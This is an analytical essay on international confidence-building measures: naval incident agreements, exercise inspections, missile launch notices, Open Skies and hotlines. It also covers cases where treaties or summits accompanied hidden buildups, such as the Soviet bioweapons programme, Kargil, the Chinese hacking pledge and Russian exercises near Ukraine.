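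Both fleets went on competing. The agreement didn't limit the size or weapons of either navy, and it excluded encounters between submarines at American insistence, according to the encyclopedia entry *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*. Lehman praised the agreement while campaigning to expand the US fleet to 600 ships. Any comfort he took from the yearly reviews didn't lead him to relax, so this was not a case of false reassurance.

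### Exercises open to inspection

The Helsinki measures of 1975 left each government to decide whether to invite observers to its exercises. Negotiations on a stricter set opened in Stockholm in January 1984 and ended in September 1986, on the dates that Lundin gives in a policy brief about the period. Darilek sets out what changed:

| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of a major exercise | 21 days | 42 days |
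| Size that requires notice | More than 25,000 troops | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
| Foreign observers | If the host chooses | Compulsory above 17,000 troops, or 5,000 for airborne or amphibious forces |
| Inspection on demand | None | Up to three a year on any state's territory, with no right of refusal |
| Very large exercises | No special rule | One to two years' notice |

Inspectors could enter within 36 hours of a request and stay for up to 48 hours. In August 1987 American officers used this right to inspect a Soviet exercise near Minsk. The Soviet Union had never before let foreign inspectors check on its forces in this way.

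A would-be attacker could either obey the rules, which meant announcing its preparations, moving more slowly and perhaps letting foreign officers walk around its camps, or break them and alert its victim. Darilek points out that refusing an inspection would itself be a warning, as in the example of the data centres.

Critics doubted that three inspections were enough. As an illustration, suppose a country holds 15 notifiable exercises in a year, one of them a cover for an invasion, and foreign inspectors pick three at random. They have a 20% chance of picking the right one. If they would see through the disguise only half the time, their chance of catching the plot falls to 10%. Inspectors with satellite photographs would choose better than at random, and some analysts at the time thought the risk of discovery would deter an attacker. But a government that had already decided on war might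 accept that risk.

The rules also let governments hold alert exercises, which test whether troops can move at short notice, without announcing them until they began. A state could therefore mass forces near a frightened neighbour during a crisis without breaking the rules. The later Vienna rules had the same exemption, which covered Russia's snap exercises near Ukraine in 2021–22.

### Warning of missile launches

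The first minutes of a missile test can look from the ground like the start of an attack. In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to announce launches that would send missiles beyond their own territory towards the other side. The Incidents at Sea Agreement also introduced notices, but these marked a danger zone for ships and aircraft without identifying the danger as a missile.

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of every long-range missile test from land or submarine, including the planned date, launch area and impact area. This closed most of the gap left by earlier agreements. Alberque and colleagues stress that the agreement still operates, although the United States and Russia now have no arms control treaty between them for the first time since 1972.

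Suppose, again with invented figures, that in a tense month an American officer thinks a single Russian launch has a 1% chance of being hostile. Suppose also that Russia announces 95% of its tests and would disguise 20% of hostile launches by announcing them as tests. An announced launch then has about a 0.2% chance of being hostile, and an unannounced one about a 14% chance. The notices therefore calm the officer when a test goes ahead as planned and give reason for alarm when a missile appears without one. The officer cannot learn from them how many missiles Russia is building.

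Ling argues that notification depends on a trade-off between what a state could gain by exploiting the notice and how much an accident would harm it. When accidents are harmful enough, even hostile states will give up the option of surprise and notify honestly, which makes the notice informative. A government that came to value surprise more than safety would have an incentive not to notify honestly, so notices are least reliable just before a planned attack.

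Washington and Moscow agreed to two more ambitious schemes: a Joint Data Exchange Center, where officers from both countries would share launch warnings, and an exchange of notices before and after each launch. Alberque and colleagues report that disputes over missile defence and a lack of trust defeated both plans. Russia and China signed a launch notification agreement in 2009, and India and Pakistan have one as well. Beijing has refused a formal agreement with Washington, citing the security of its operations and the risk of giving away intelligence, but it did notify the United States and some other countries before it tested an intercontinental missile over the Pacific in 2024.

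### Open Skies

President Eisenhower proposed in 1955 that the two superpowers let each other's aircraft photograph their territory. ROLES, a research group at the University of Tokyo, points out that the idea was to check on future disarmament, and that it came before spy satellites. A treaty followed only in 1992 and entered into force in 2002. It let more than thirty states fly unarmed aircraft with agreed cameras over any part of each other's territory at 72 hours' notice, and every member could buy copies of the pictures. Members made more than 1,500 flights. Governments without satellites benefited most, because they no longer had to rely on the United States to tell them what was happening.

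Russia then limited the length of flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed territory on the Baltic, and barred them from a strip along the border with Georgia's breakaway regions. The United States cited these limits when it left the treaty in November 2020. Russia argued that the United States could still get the pictures through its allies, and it left in December 2021, two months before it invaded Ukraine. The remaining members still fly over one another, but they mostly have little to fear from each other.

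It is hard to name a crisis that the Open Skies treaty prevented, but the treaty did reveal a change in Russian behaviour. Russia had accepted flights over all its territory, and when it began to restrict some of them, its neighbours could ask why. The restrictions did not prove that an attack was coming, since Russia might only have wanted to hide its air defences, but they gave other members a reason to watch it more closely by other means.

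### What the statistics can tell

These cases are famous partly because they went well, so they are poor evidence of how such measures usually turn out. Political scientists in Germany tried to cover the whole field in Tübingen University's *Dataset on Confidence-Building Measures*, which identifies 303 treaties and organisations that linked past or present rivals between 1945 and 2006. The user's manual, by Bernauer, Brugger and colleagues, lists 187 treaties between two states, 61 among several, and 55 international organisations. The data cover 125 rivalries, with one observation per pair of states per year, for a total of 5,959.

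The researchers gave every measure a score for how effective they expected it to be:

| Score | What the measure involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Giving information once | A declaration of peaceful intentions |
| 2 | Promising once to do or avoid something | India and Pakistan's 1992 declaration against chemical weapons |
| 3 | Exchanging information repeatedly | The Incidents at Sea Agreement |
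| 4 | Accepting lasting limits that others can verify | The treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) |
| 5 | Merging part of defence or foreign policy | NATO |

The coders scored each agreement from its text, on the theory that more demanding promises are more convincing. The scores therefore measure how much a government took on, not whether crises became rarer. The coders also counted each agreement as active from the day it was signed and in most cases never recorded its end, so a promise that a state later abandoned can stay in the data. Their scale also ranks NATO as the strongest kind of confidence-building measure, although an alliance is very different from hotlines and notices of exercises.

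Hasenclever, Bernauer and Kamis used the data in a paper that was still under review when the manual came out. Their title calls these measures the "missing link" in the democratic peace, the observation that democracies hardly ever fight each other. Dembinski and colleagues (2009), in *Managing Rivalries*, likewise argue that institutions between democracies cause the stability between them. The institutions may have caused the peace, but France and West Germany would also have found it much easier to plan their defence together once they had stopped expecting to fight. Joint institutions and peace would be correlated in either case.

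Treaties that limit non-nuclear forces in Europe provide better evidence of what lasts. *Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe* (Lippert, 2025) lists agreements from the end of the First World War to 2015. None of the caps that rival great powers set on each other's arsenals still operates. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles have ended, and the CFE Treaty, which limited tanks and other heavy weapons, is suspended. Agreements about particular places have lasted better. Those restricting military use of Svalbard, in the Arctic, and the Åland Islands, in the Baltic, are both more than a century old and still in force.

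This makes sense because a cap on battleships or tanks becomes a worse deal for one of the parties whenever technology or alliances change, while a demilitarized island remains much the same. Still, a treaty can stay in force without achieving much. Lippert lists the 2008 peace plan for Georgia as in force, but Russian troops have never left the country's breakaway regions.

### Did the measures help, or had relations already improved?

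Lippert also rated how governments saw Europe's prospects at different times. Governments signed 29 of 37 agreements in periods that Lippert rates as optimistic. Those periods cover about 34 years, compared with about 69 pessimistic years, so governments signed roughly seven times as many agreements per year when they were hopeful. The gap is large, though some of it reflects the two world wars, after which the victors wrote terms for the losers and felt hopeful about the result. It is also easier to rate a period as optimistic when you already know which agreements governments signed in it.

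Rivals tend to sign confidence-building measures when relations are already improving, and improving relations would make crises rarer without any agreement. This selection problem can make a measure look effective when it isn't. Suppose there are 100 pairs of rivals, half with improving relations and half with worsening relations. Over the next five years, an improving pair has a 10% chance of a crisis and a worsening pair has a 40% chance. If 40 improving pairs and 10 worsening pairs sign a measure that has no effect, we would still expect crises in only 16% of the pairs that signed, compared with 34% of those that didn't.

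The 50 pairs that signed can expect 8 crises, a rate of 16%, and the 50 that did not sign can expect 17, a rate of 34%. The measure had no effect, but comparing the two groups would suggest that it cut crises by more than half. Comparing signers with non-signers among improving pairs alone would correct the error, but researchers rarely know which pairs are improving.

Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in March 1985, halfway through the negotiations over the Stockholm rules, and three years after the talks ended the communist governments of Eastern Europe were falling. The rules never had to restrain a Soviet leader who wanted to frighten Poland. In *The Preconditions of Confidence-Building*, Fisher says that nobody has clearly established a causal link between Europe's measures and the change in East–West relations. The measures may have altered how the two sides saw each other, helped along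 a change that had already begun, or made no difference. Ling's statistical work supports this doubt, since it found several factors that make rivals more likely to sign such agreements, and some of those could plausibly affect the risk of a crisis too.

One kind of evidence that could separate the effect of a measure from the effect of better relations is what happens when relations worsen for an unrelated reason. The détente that helped produce the Incidents at Sea Agreement had collapsed by 1980, yet Lehman reported fewer incidents in 1985 than before the signing. If détente alone had kept the ships apart, incidents should have risen again. Another possible explanation is that the young officers who had worried Moscow in 1970 were by then fifteen years older and more experienced.

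Another test is to compare what an agreement covers with what it leaves out. If incidents between surface ships fell by 60% after 1972 and dangerous encounters between submarines fell by 55%, the rules would deserve little credit, because they applied only to the surface. Outsiders can't make this comparison because both navies keep their submarine encounters secret. An incident in 1988 provides limited evidence of a similar kind. Soviet ships bumped American ships in the Black Sea even though relations were warmer than they had been for years. The Americans were asserting a right to pass through Soviet territorial waters, but the 1972 agreement dealt with the high seas.

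Researchers could also compare rivals who signed with rivals who were just as willing to sign but failed for some outside reason, such as a lost election, and see whether those who failed had more crises. Nobody has done this for most measures. The best evidence at present is the kind Lehman described, where one side complained and the other changed a particular practice afterwards.

The selection problem seriously weakens the claim that signing an agreement will calm a rivalry. It does much less harm to the claim that a rival who signs is safer than one who refuses. In the example, a pair that signs has an 80% chance of being an improving pair, compared with 50% among all pairs, even though the agreement does nothing. The inference works only because few of the worsening pairs signed, and it would fail for a measure they could sign without giving up much.

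### What the successful measures share

Alberque and colleagues find that modest, clearly defined agreements between two states have endured, while broad and intrusive ones often failed because the parties did not share enough security interests. An officer on a ship's bridge can tell whether he is pointing a gun at someone, but experts have disagreed for decades about whether missile defence systems threaten "strategic stability", which weakens agreements that depend on the answer.

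These measures were also used constantly. Ships met every week and missile tests happened every year, so each side could see whether the other was keeping its word, and officers got into the habit of complying. By contrast, a promise to consult in an emergency may go untested until one happens.

The United States and the Soviet Union also both had something to lose without such measures. In *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions*, Redden and Saunders (2012) attribute the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement to a shared fear of escalation, détente, and the two navies' increasingly similar spying on each other. The United States and China lacked these conditions. They had agreed in 1998 to consult on safety at sea and in the air, and both were already bound by international rules of navigation. But in April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane, killing the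 Chinese pilot, and in 2009 Chinese vessels harassed the survey ship USNS *Impeccable* south of Hainan.

Redden and Saunders argue that the rules were adequate, and that China sometimes broke them on purpose to make American surveillance near its coast more dangerous and expensive. Training can correct careless officers, but better rules do little to stop deliberate risk-taking, which China would have to be persuaded to give up. It might help if the Chinese navy did more surveillance off other countries' coasts, since it would then want the same protection for its own ships. Redden and Saunders thought in 2012 that this might take 10 to 15 years.

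Inspection rights made some measures more useful, but they also seem to have made them more fragile. The Tübingen scale gives the CFE Treaty, which includes inspections, a higher score than the Incidents at Sea Agreement. Yet the CFE Treaty is suspended, while American and Russian naval officers were still holding their yearly review in Moscow in July 2018, four years after Russia annexed Crimea, according to the U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2018 Statement* (2018). A navy gives up very little by promising not to shine searchlights at people, so it has little reason to stop. Letting foreign officers inspect an army is a much bigger concession, and governments withdraw it when they have something to hide or fall out with each other.

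A government that judged its rival by the continuing naval reviews would have missed most of what changed between 2014 and 2022. It would have learned more from the limits on flights over Kaliningrad.

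## When did such measures accompany or hide a buildup?

In the spring of 1972, the Soviet Union and the United States signed two agreements about six weeks apart. The Soviet Union broadly kept the agreement on naval incidents, but it violated the international ban on biological weapons from the day the ban took effect until the Soviet state collapsed. A government can keep one promise while deceiving its rival about another, so the rival has to judge each promise separately.

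### Germ weapons under a ban

The Biological Weapons Convention forbids its members to develop, produce or stockpile germ weapons. Britain proposed it after the United States announced in November 1969 that it was ending its own programme. The British draft would also have banned research and allowed on-site inspections, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014). At the end of 1971, a few months before the signing, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its germ weapons programme.

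Smithson (2025), in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, puts the workforce of the Soviet bioweapons programme at about 65,000 people in 40 to 50 facilities. Much of the work went to Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that the government set up in 1973, and many of its plants also made medicines for people and animals. Even the scientists were told, at the second of four secrecy levels, that they were defending the country against an aggressive American programme, and they learned only at the third that their work was for attack.

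American agencies had helped make that story believable. After Washington ended its weapons programme, they went on using a double agent to tell Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing it. The White House found out in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year. Leitenberg interviewed Soviet officials and scientists and concluded that the messages had not affected the decision to break the ban.

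Western governments could see very little from outside, because a germ weapons plant has few features that a satellite can pick out and its fermenters look like those that make drugs or beer. The CIA had also judged in 1969 that political considerations would strongly discourage the Soviet Union from using such weapons first. Smithson considers this estimate badly wrong, since Soviet plans for total war called for biological attacks on some American and NATO targets alongside nuclear ones.

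In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military compound in Sverdlovsk after maintenance staff failed to replace a filter, and at least 68 people died. When the American embassy asked for an explanation in March 1980, the Soviet government replied that people had eaten meat from infected animals. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) describes how American analysts quickly rejected this story. They thought contaminated meat alone could not explain deaths that continued for nearly two months, and soldiers rather than civilian doctors had dealt with the outbreak.

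The CIA also asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long supported the ban, to look at the evidence. He doubted the agency's conclusion, partly because its reports came mostly second-hand from Soviet doctors. An American professor who had been living in the city remembered nothing unusual. In 1986 Soviet physicians who had worked on the outbreak met Meselson in Moscow, and in 1988 some of them toured the United States and presented their account to more than 200 scientists and arms control specialists. They had autopsy photographs showing damaged intestines and daily counts of new patients, and they suspected a 29-ton batch of bone meal that farmers had fed to their animals. In *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson (1988) called their account plausible and argued that the American version needed a careful review.

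All this detail came from one government, which also controlled access to the city, so it should have counted as roughly one piece of evidence. Some of it also counted against the government's account. About 70% of the patients lived in the south of the city or its nearby suburbs, almost a third of those with supposed intestinal anthrax worked at one ceramics factory, and only one patient was a child. The physicians offered an explanation for each of these facts. They said, for example, that the factory had sold infected meat to its workers and that children ate inspected meat at school.

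Meselson's team could visit only in June 1992 and August 1993. It found that nearly all the victims had been in a narrow strip of the city that ran downwind from the compound and past the ceramics factory. Autopsy slides of tissue from between the lungs showed that the victims had inhaled the spores. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, which the team published in 1994, concluded that the spores had come from the military facility. The size of the leak remained in dispute. Meselson put it at a gram or less, which would be consistent with defensive research, while American analysts thought it was several pounds.

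Members of the convention had meanwhile tried to make it more reassuring by agreeing at a 1986 conference to exchange data every year. The BWC Implementation Support Unit, which helps governments run the treaty, has records of these returns from 1987 onwards. In its return, the Soviet Union listed the Sverdlovsk facility but said it held no pathogens. Meselson mentioned this in his article and sensibly suggested that both countries open such facilities to each other's scientists.

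The deception lasted until Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in October 1989. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) published internal papers showing how officials reacted. When the foreign ministry suggested a small exchange of information with the Americans, the defence minister objected that it would contradict everything Moscow had already said. In August 1990 Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, told his American counterpart, "We have no biological weapons." British and American experts who visited some of the sites in January 1991 came away more suspicious than before.

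Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, finally admitted to the programme in 1992. He promised to abolish it and dismiss the officials responsible, but Leitenberg says Yeltsin did neither. Russia agreed that September to let foreigners into its military laboratories, then drew out talks on the details until they collapsed in 1996. Zilinskas (2016) writes in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that officials under Vladimir Putin went back to claiming the Soviet programme had been purely defensive.

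### The Lahore summit and the Kargil war

In February 1999 India's prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, travelled to Lahore by bus to meet his Pakistani counterpart, Nawaz Sharif. Both countries had tested nuclear weapons the previous May. In *The Lahore Declaration (and Joint Statement)* and a memorandum, the two governments agreed to announce ballistic missile tests, warn each other of any nuclear accident, and refrain from further nuclear tests. They also reaffirmed the 1972 Simla agreement, in which each had promised to respect the line that divides Kashmir.

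Pakistani soldiers had already begun crossing that line. The Kargil Review Committee (2000), an official Indian inquiry, used captured diaries to reconstruct what happened. Scouting parties crossed in late January or early February, set up bases close to the line, and moved forward in April after heavy snow. Shepherds working for Indian military intelligence discovered them on 3 May. The fighting to drive them out killed 474 Indian soldiers and airmen.

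India had received some warnings. In June 1998 the head of its domestic intelligence service wrote to the prime minister and several others about activity across the line, but left out the three officials best placed to act on the report. The foreign intelligence service missed two extra Pakistani battalions, and its aircraft didn't photograph the area between October 1998 and May 1999. Army helicopters flew over the intruders, who hid when they heard them coming.

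People disagree about whether the summit contributed to the surprise. *The Lie Nailed*, an article in the Indian news magazine Outlook, cites an unpublished part of the inquiry to say that only a quarter of 45 intelligence reports reached the committee meant to assess them. It blames the complacency that surrounded Vajpayee's trip. But in its published findings, the inquiry said it found no operational-level assessment to suggest that Lahore had led officials to lower their guard. The government that held the summit also appointed the inquiry, so the inquiry may have had a reason to be lenient. Still, the dates support its conclusion, since the June letter went astray eight months before the summit and the last reconnaissance flight took place four months before it.

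The inquiry blamed a roughly twenty-year-old belief that nobody would attack across those mountains. Retired Indian commanders told it that such an operation made no military sense, because the intruders could not be supplied for long. The inquiry concluded that Pakistan had expected other countries to impose a ceasefire before supplies ran out.

Vajpayee seems to have trusted Sharif more than he should have. Magzter's *The Iron Fist* says Vajpayee was the person most surprised and was still trying to understand Sharif's motives in mid-May. The inquiry thought Sharif probably knew the broad plan when he welcomed Vajpayee. Outlook reported that Sharif admitted in 2024 that Pakistan had violated the agreement, but a former Indian envoy told StratNews Global that Sharif had privately blamed the army. If Sharif knew little, his friendliness at Lahore was sincere, but it was poor evidence of what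 his generals were doing.

### A pledge against commercial hacking

In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" hacking to steal trade secrets to benefit its own companies. American companies had complained of such thefts for years. In 2014 American prosecutors had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking, and in the weeks before the meeting American officials let it be known that they were preparing sanctions.

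Hacking by groups based in China did appear to fall. The security company FireEye, which tracked 72 such groups, reported in June 2016 that the number of networks they broke into each month had fallen from more than 60 in early 2013 to fewer than 10. But the decline had begun by mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge, and was steepest in the summer of 2015, when the threat of sanctions was most immediate.

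Changes within China may also have reduced the number of detected break-ins. Xi was reorganising the armed forces and cracking down on corruption, which would have made it riskier for officers to hack for private clients. Work also moved from military units to the Ministry of State Security, whose hackers were generally harder to detect. This could make a fall in hacking look larger than it was. For example, if hackers break into 60 networks a month and defenders find half of them, the count is 30. If the hackers cut back to 45 but become so careful that defenders find only a fifth, the count drops to 9, a fall of 70%, although actual break-ins fell by only 25%.

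A senior official at the US National Security Agency said in November 2018 that China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed, though he accepted that the number of attacks had dropped sharply after 2015. A month later, American prosecutors charged two men working with China's Ministry of State Security over a hacking campaign against companies that manage other firms' computer systems. The prosecutors dated the campaign from 2014, so at least one large operation had continued while China seemed to be complying.

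The United States held back the sanctions but kept monitoring Chinese hacking. In 2016 the head of the National Security Agency told senators that Chinese hackers were still breaking into American companies, and that he couldn't yet tell whether they were passing what they took to Chinese firms. This was difficult to establish because the pledge banned theft for commercial gain but not for military use, and a stolen aircraft design might help a manufacturer, an air force or both.

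### A remark about the Spratly Islands

At the same meeting in Washington, Xi told reporters that China "does not intend to pursue militarization" of the Spratly Islands, a group of reefs in the South China Sea that several countries claim. Chinese dredgers had already created more than a thousand hectares of land there, with room for three runways about three kilometres long. By the end of 2016, satellite photographs showed anti-aircraft guns on all seven of China's artificial islands. In 2018, American news outlets reported that China had added anti-ship and anti-aircraft missiles.

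Few governments relied on Xi's remark. The United States and the other claimants could follow the construction in commercial satellite pictures, and an American destroyer sailed close to one of the reefs a month later. Xi could have made the remark whatever his plans were. He described an intention at the time, but promised nothing about the future and did not define militarisation.

Chinese officials later argued that defensive weapons were legitimate and that American patrols had militarised the area. When the guns appeared, the defence ministry compared them to a slingshot kept ready against a threatening stranger outside the house. Xi may really have changed his mind in response to the patrols, which might explain when the missiles arrived. But runways long enough for bombers were already under construction when he spoke, so a change of mind does not explain why the islands were ready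 for missiles.

### Russian exercises and claimed withdrawals

The Vienna Document, which succeeded the Stockholm rules, requires European states to announce exercises of 9,000 troops or more and to invite foreign observers at 13,000. Russia declared 12,700 troops for its 2017 exercise with Belarus, but Western governments thought the true number was several times higher. In 2020 it announced an exercise in southern Russia with about 80,000 participants and said 12,900 of them counted under the document.

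Hughes (2021), in *Undermining a measure of confidence*, examined how NATO responded to Soviet and Russian exercises between 1980 and 2017. Breaches of the letter or spirit of the rules alarmed NATO more consistently than an exercise's size or weapons did, and NATO treated these breaches as a sign of hostile intent. Krepon likewise recommended a higher state of alert whenever a rival ignores an agreed guideline.

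Russia had also used an exercise as cover in February 2014, when it called a snap exercise of about 150,000 troops while its forces were seizing Crimea. In April 2021, after a buildup near Ukraine, Russia's defence minister announced that the troops would return to their bases, but American officials estimated in May that about 80,000 had stayed.

The same thing happened on a larger scale the following winter. Ukraine used the Vienna Document to demand an explanation of the new buildup, but Russia did not give one. On 15 February 2022 Moscow announced that some units were going home after exercises and released film of departing tanks. Share prices rose and oil prices fell that day. American officials replied that Russia had added up to 7,000 troops. Russian forces in Belarus were due to leave when a joint exercise ended on 20 February, but they stayed, and four days later some of them advanced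 towards Kyiv.

The announced withdrawals convinced very few governments, because Washington and London had spent months publishing what they knew about the invasion plans. Several European governments doubted that Russia would invade, but mostly for a different reason. The head of the French armed forces later said his intelligence services had thought the cost of conquering Ukraine would be monstrous. President Zelensky also played down the danger in public, partly to protect the economy from panic.

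### Who was falsely reassured?

Only some of the receivers in these cases both trusted the sender too much and relaxed their precautions because of it.

| Case | Who was too confident | Precautions relaxed as a result | Best description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet germ weapons | Some Western scientists | Scientists urged their government to reconsider its accusations | False reassurance among some experts, but not in the US government after 1980 |
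| Lahore and Kargil | Probably Vajpayee | None that the inquiry could find | Surprise, with false reassurance unproven |
| Commercial hacking | Anyone who credited the pledge with the whole fall | Washington held back sanctions | Partial restraint, followed by changed aims or better concealment |
| Spratly Islands | Few | None clearly | Open breach that fooled few |
| Invasion of Ukraine | Some investors | Little by governments | Open breach that fooled few |

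The germ weapons case is the clearest example of false reassurance, but even there the treaty did not disarm the United States. The country had already decided to give up its biological weapons and destroyed them in 1971 and 1972, before the treaty took effect. The treaty's main effect was to let the Soviet Union present an accusation as an attack on arms control, which reasonable people in the West found persuasive.

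A change in Chinese aims could explain why hacking increased after 2017 despite the pledge, since relations between the two countries were much worse in 2018 than in 2015. It does not explain the campaign that continued throughout. Different parts of the Chinese state may have behaved differently. The same could be true of Sharif and his army, and of Yeltsin and the Russian generals. A receiver judging whether the sender is sincere may therefore be judging several people who disagree.

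### How a promise and a buildup can coexist

A rival can keep a promise and still pursue the same goal through activities the promise doesn't cover. The hacking pledge did not cover theft for military purposes. Xi's remark concerned only the Spratlys, and in 2016 China placed missiles on the Paracels, another disputed group. After negotiators dropped the ban on research from the germ weapons treaty, a laboratory full of anthrax could pass as a defensive project. Before being reassured by a promise, the receiver should look for the closest permitted activity that would serve the same purpose.

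Activity below the reporting threshold can still be detected, because it leaves a pattern. Suppose that 5% of honest large exercises happen to fall just under the limit for observers, compared with 50% of exercises whose organisers want to avoid observers. One such exercise then multiplies the odds of evasion by 10, and a second multiplies them by 10 again if the two are independent. Troop figures of 12,700 and 12,900 against a limit of 13,000 should therefore have worried the neighbours more than an openly declared exercise of 20,000.

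Declarations that nobody could check gave the receiver almost no information, since a cheating government would fill in the same forms as an honest one. The forms have since become more demanding, and the UN's disarmament office lists past offensive programmes among the subjects governments should report. But *Biological Weapons Convention (2023)* finds that South Africa's return does not match what court proceedings and public hearings revealed about its apartheid-era programme, and that South Africa is not the only such case.

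A government that makes a false declaration also has a reason to keep lying, as the Soviet defence minister's objection showed. Such declarations would be more credible if inspectors could test them. Smithson points out that UN inspectors in Iraq in the 1990s uncovered a germ weapons programme hidden among ordinary laboratories, which was commonly believed to be impossible. But the Security Council had imposed the inspectors' powers after a war, and few governments would grant such powers voluntarily.

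Agreements signed to buy time are the hardest to identify, because the evidence is usually in the signing government's private papers. Krepon warns that rivals will sometimes fear a first step is a Trojan horse. In both the Soviet and Pakistani cases, preparations had begun before the signing, so the whole government cannot have made a sincere promise and later abandoned it, but this does not prove that anyone signed in order to deceive. Zilinskas suggests that Soviet biologists used the prospect of weapons partly to win support for genetic engineering, a field that official dogma had held back. The diplomats who signed the treaty and the scientists who broke it may have been pursuing unrelated goals.

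The receiver faces much the same problem whether or not the sender is honest. It needs to know which side benefits more from the time gained, and it can often judge that without knowing the sender's motives. A pause in which only one side can safely prepare is a bad deal for the other side, even if its partner is honest, because of the power shift problem.

### Why receivers discount warnings

People who have worked for an agreement have a motive to doubt evidence against it. Meselson had campaigned for the ban on germ weapons, and the accusation threatened it. Western leaders had other interests to protect. George H. W. Bush had German reunification and much else to settle with Mikhail Gorbachev, and he did not mention germ weapons when they met at Malta in December 1989, a few weeks after Pasechnik's defection. American and British officials then raised the matter privately on as many as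 fifteen occasions in 1990 and 1991. They believed the warning, but by keeping their concerns private they left the public less well informed than they were.

A rival's good behaviour in one area can also make a warning about another seem unlikely. Gorbachev was cutting nuclear weapons and withdrawing troops while his government was hiding the germ programme. Leitenberg says Politburo papers prove Gorbachev knew of the programme, and Smithson reports that he approved a five-year plan for it in 1987. Hoffman thinks Gorbachev's role before May 1990 is unclear, since officials lied to their own leaders too. Whichever is correct, Gorbachev's concessions on missiles, though real evidence about missiles, were much weaker evidence about anthrax.

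Warnings also lose credibility when their source has been wrong. In the 1980s American officials accused the Soviet Union's allies of using a toxin called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, and Meselson helped to show that the accusation was unfounded. It was reasonable for him to trust the same agencies less over Sverdlovsk. But their mistake about yellow rain was not evidence for the Soviet explanation of Sverdlovsk, which still needed to be tested.

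Scientists and intelligence officers also apply different standards of proof. If there is a 70% chance that a rival is cheating, a careful scientist might well decline to publish the claim, but a defence ministry would be foolish to ignore it. This causes trouble when officials or voters take "not proven" to mean "probably innocent".

The most damaging mistake in several of these cases was to assume that a rival would see the same drawbacks to an action. The CIA in 1969, India's generals before Kargil and French intelligence before the invasion of Ukraine all judged that the feared act would make little sense. In the Indian and French cases, the attack did fail to achieve its aims, so the analysts were largely right about its drawbacks but wrong to assume that the other side agreed. This mistake didn't require a treaty or summit, although a friendly summit would make it more likely.

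A warning can also fail without anybody rejecting it. In India the intelligence letter did not reach the right officials, and the committee that should have assessed such reports had been without a chairman for 18 months. Surprises sometimes result from administrative failures like these, rather than from the wishful thinking people tend to look for afterward.

### The failures that nobody found

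These five cases became known because something went wrong for the sender, whether a scientist defected, a shepherd saw strangers on a ridge, or an army crossed a border in daylight. An undiscovered violation looks the same as a success. If the Soviet programme had ended quietly in 1985, historians might now cite the germ weapons treaty as proof that countries can keep a promise without inspections.

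Large programmes are also more likely to be exposed than small ones. Suppose each person in a secret programme has a 1 in 200,000 chance each year of defecting and revealing it. With 65,000 workers, the chance of at least one such defection within 14 years is about 99%. With 500 workers it is about 3%. The real odds depend on how much each person knows and how closely the police watch them, but the difference would remain very large. Analysts who learn only from the Soviet example may expect a leak that is unlikely to come from a smaller project.

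The record is also biased in the other direction, because false alarms that a hotline call settled in minutes and sincere promises that governments kept for decades get little attention. So the five cases can show how reassurance fails, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does.

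## Do hotlines reveal a rival's intentions?

A hotline lets one government send another a message quickly, with no doubt about who sent it. The existence of a hotline, like that of other measures for preventing accidents, is weak evidence of either side's long-term aims. How a government uses the line can be better evidence. But governments have used hotlines to stall and threaten as well as to explain themselves, and they have ignored calls for reasons that had little to do with war.

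### The Moscow line

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev sometimes took many hours to arrive, and Kennedy's advisers had to guess from contradictory letters what Moscow wanted. Miller (2020) recounts in *Nuclear Hotlines* that Washington proposed a direct link that December, Moscow accepted in April 1963, and the line opened on 30 August. Officials chose a teletype, which sends typed text, because they feared that a telephone would lead to hasty decisions and mistranslations.

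Apart from news of Kennedy's assassination, the line carried no substantive messages until 5 June 1967, when Israel went to war with its Arab neighbours. Lyndon Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, exchanged 20 messages in the next six days, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the war.

The Soviet side did not use the hotline in the three weeks before the war, while the crisis grew. Simon and Simon (2017), in *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War*, doubt that Kosygin's first message was a sincere attempt to stop the fighting. It arrived six hours after the war began, proposed nothing specific, and mentioned only Egypt and Israel, although Syria and Jordan were fighting too. Simon and Simon suspect that Moscow had drafted it beforehand to gain time for its allies. The evidence is circumstantial, and they accept that Soviet leaders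 may not have known how the war was going.

The next day Johnson complained that the Soviet press was accusing American aircraft of fighting for Israel, and told Kosygin, "you know where our carriers are". Moscow asked its naval crews in the Mediterranean, who had seen no American planes take part, and the Soviet media stopped making the accusation. Johnson's denial worked because the Soviet navy could check it. But Kosygin never told him the result, so American diplomats kept rebutting a charge that Moscow had already dropped.

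On 8 June Johnson used the line to explain an incident involving the USS *Liberty*, an American ship that Israeli forces had attacked. Kosygin passed the explanation on to Egypt and told Johnson that he had. Two days later, with Israeli troops advancing in Syria, Kosygin threatened action, "including military", unless they stopped. Johnson sent the US Sixth Fleet towards the Syrian coast. Israel soon halted, having taken the Golan Heights. Meanwhile a Soviet intelligence officer had arranged lunch with an American official to find out how Washington would respond if Soviet forces intervened, but the leaders finished their exchange before the two met. When a hotline is fast, both governments can end up making decisions before they hear from their other sources.

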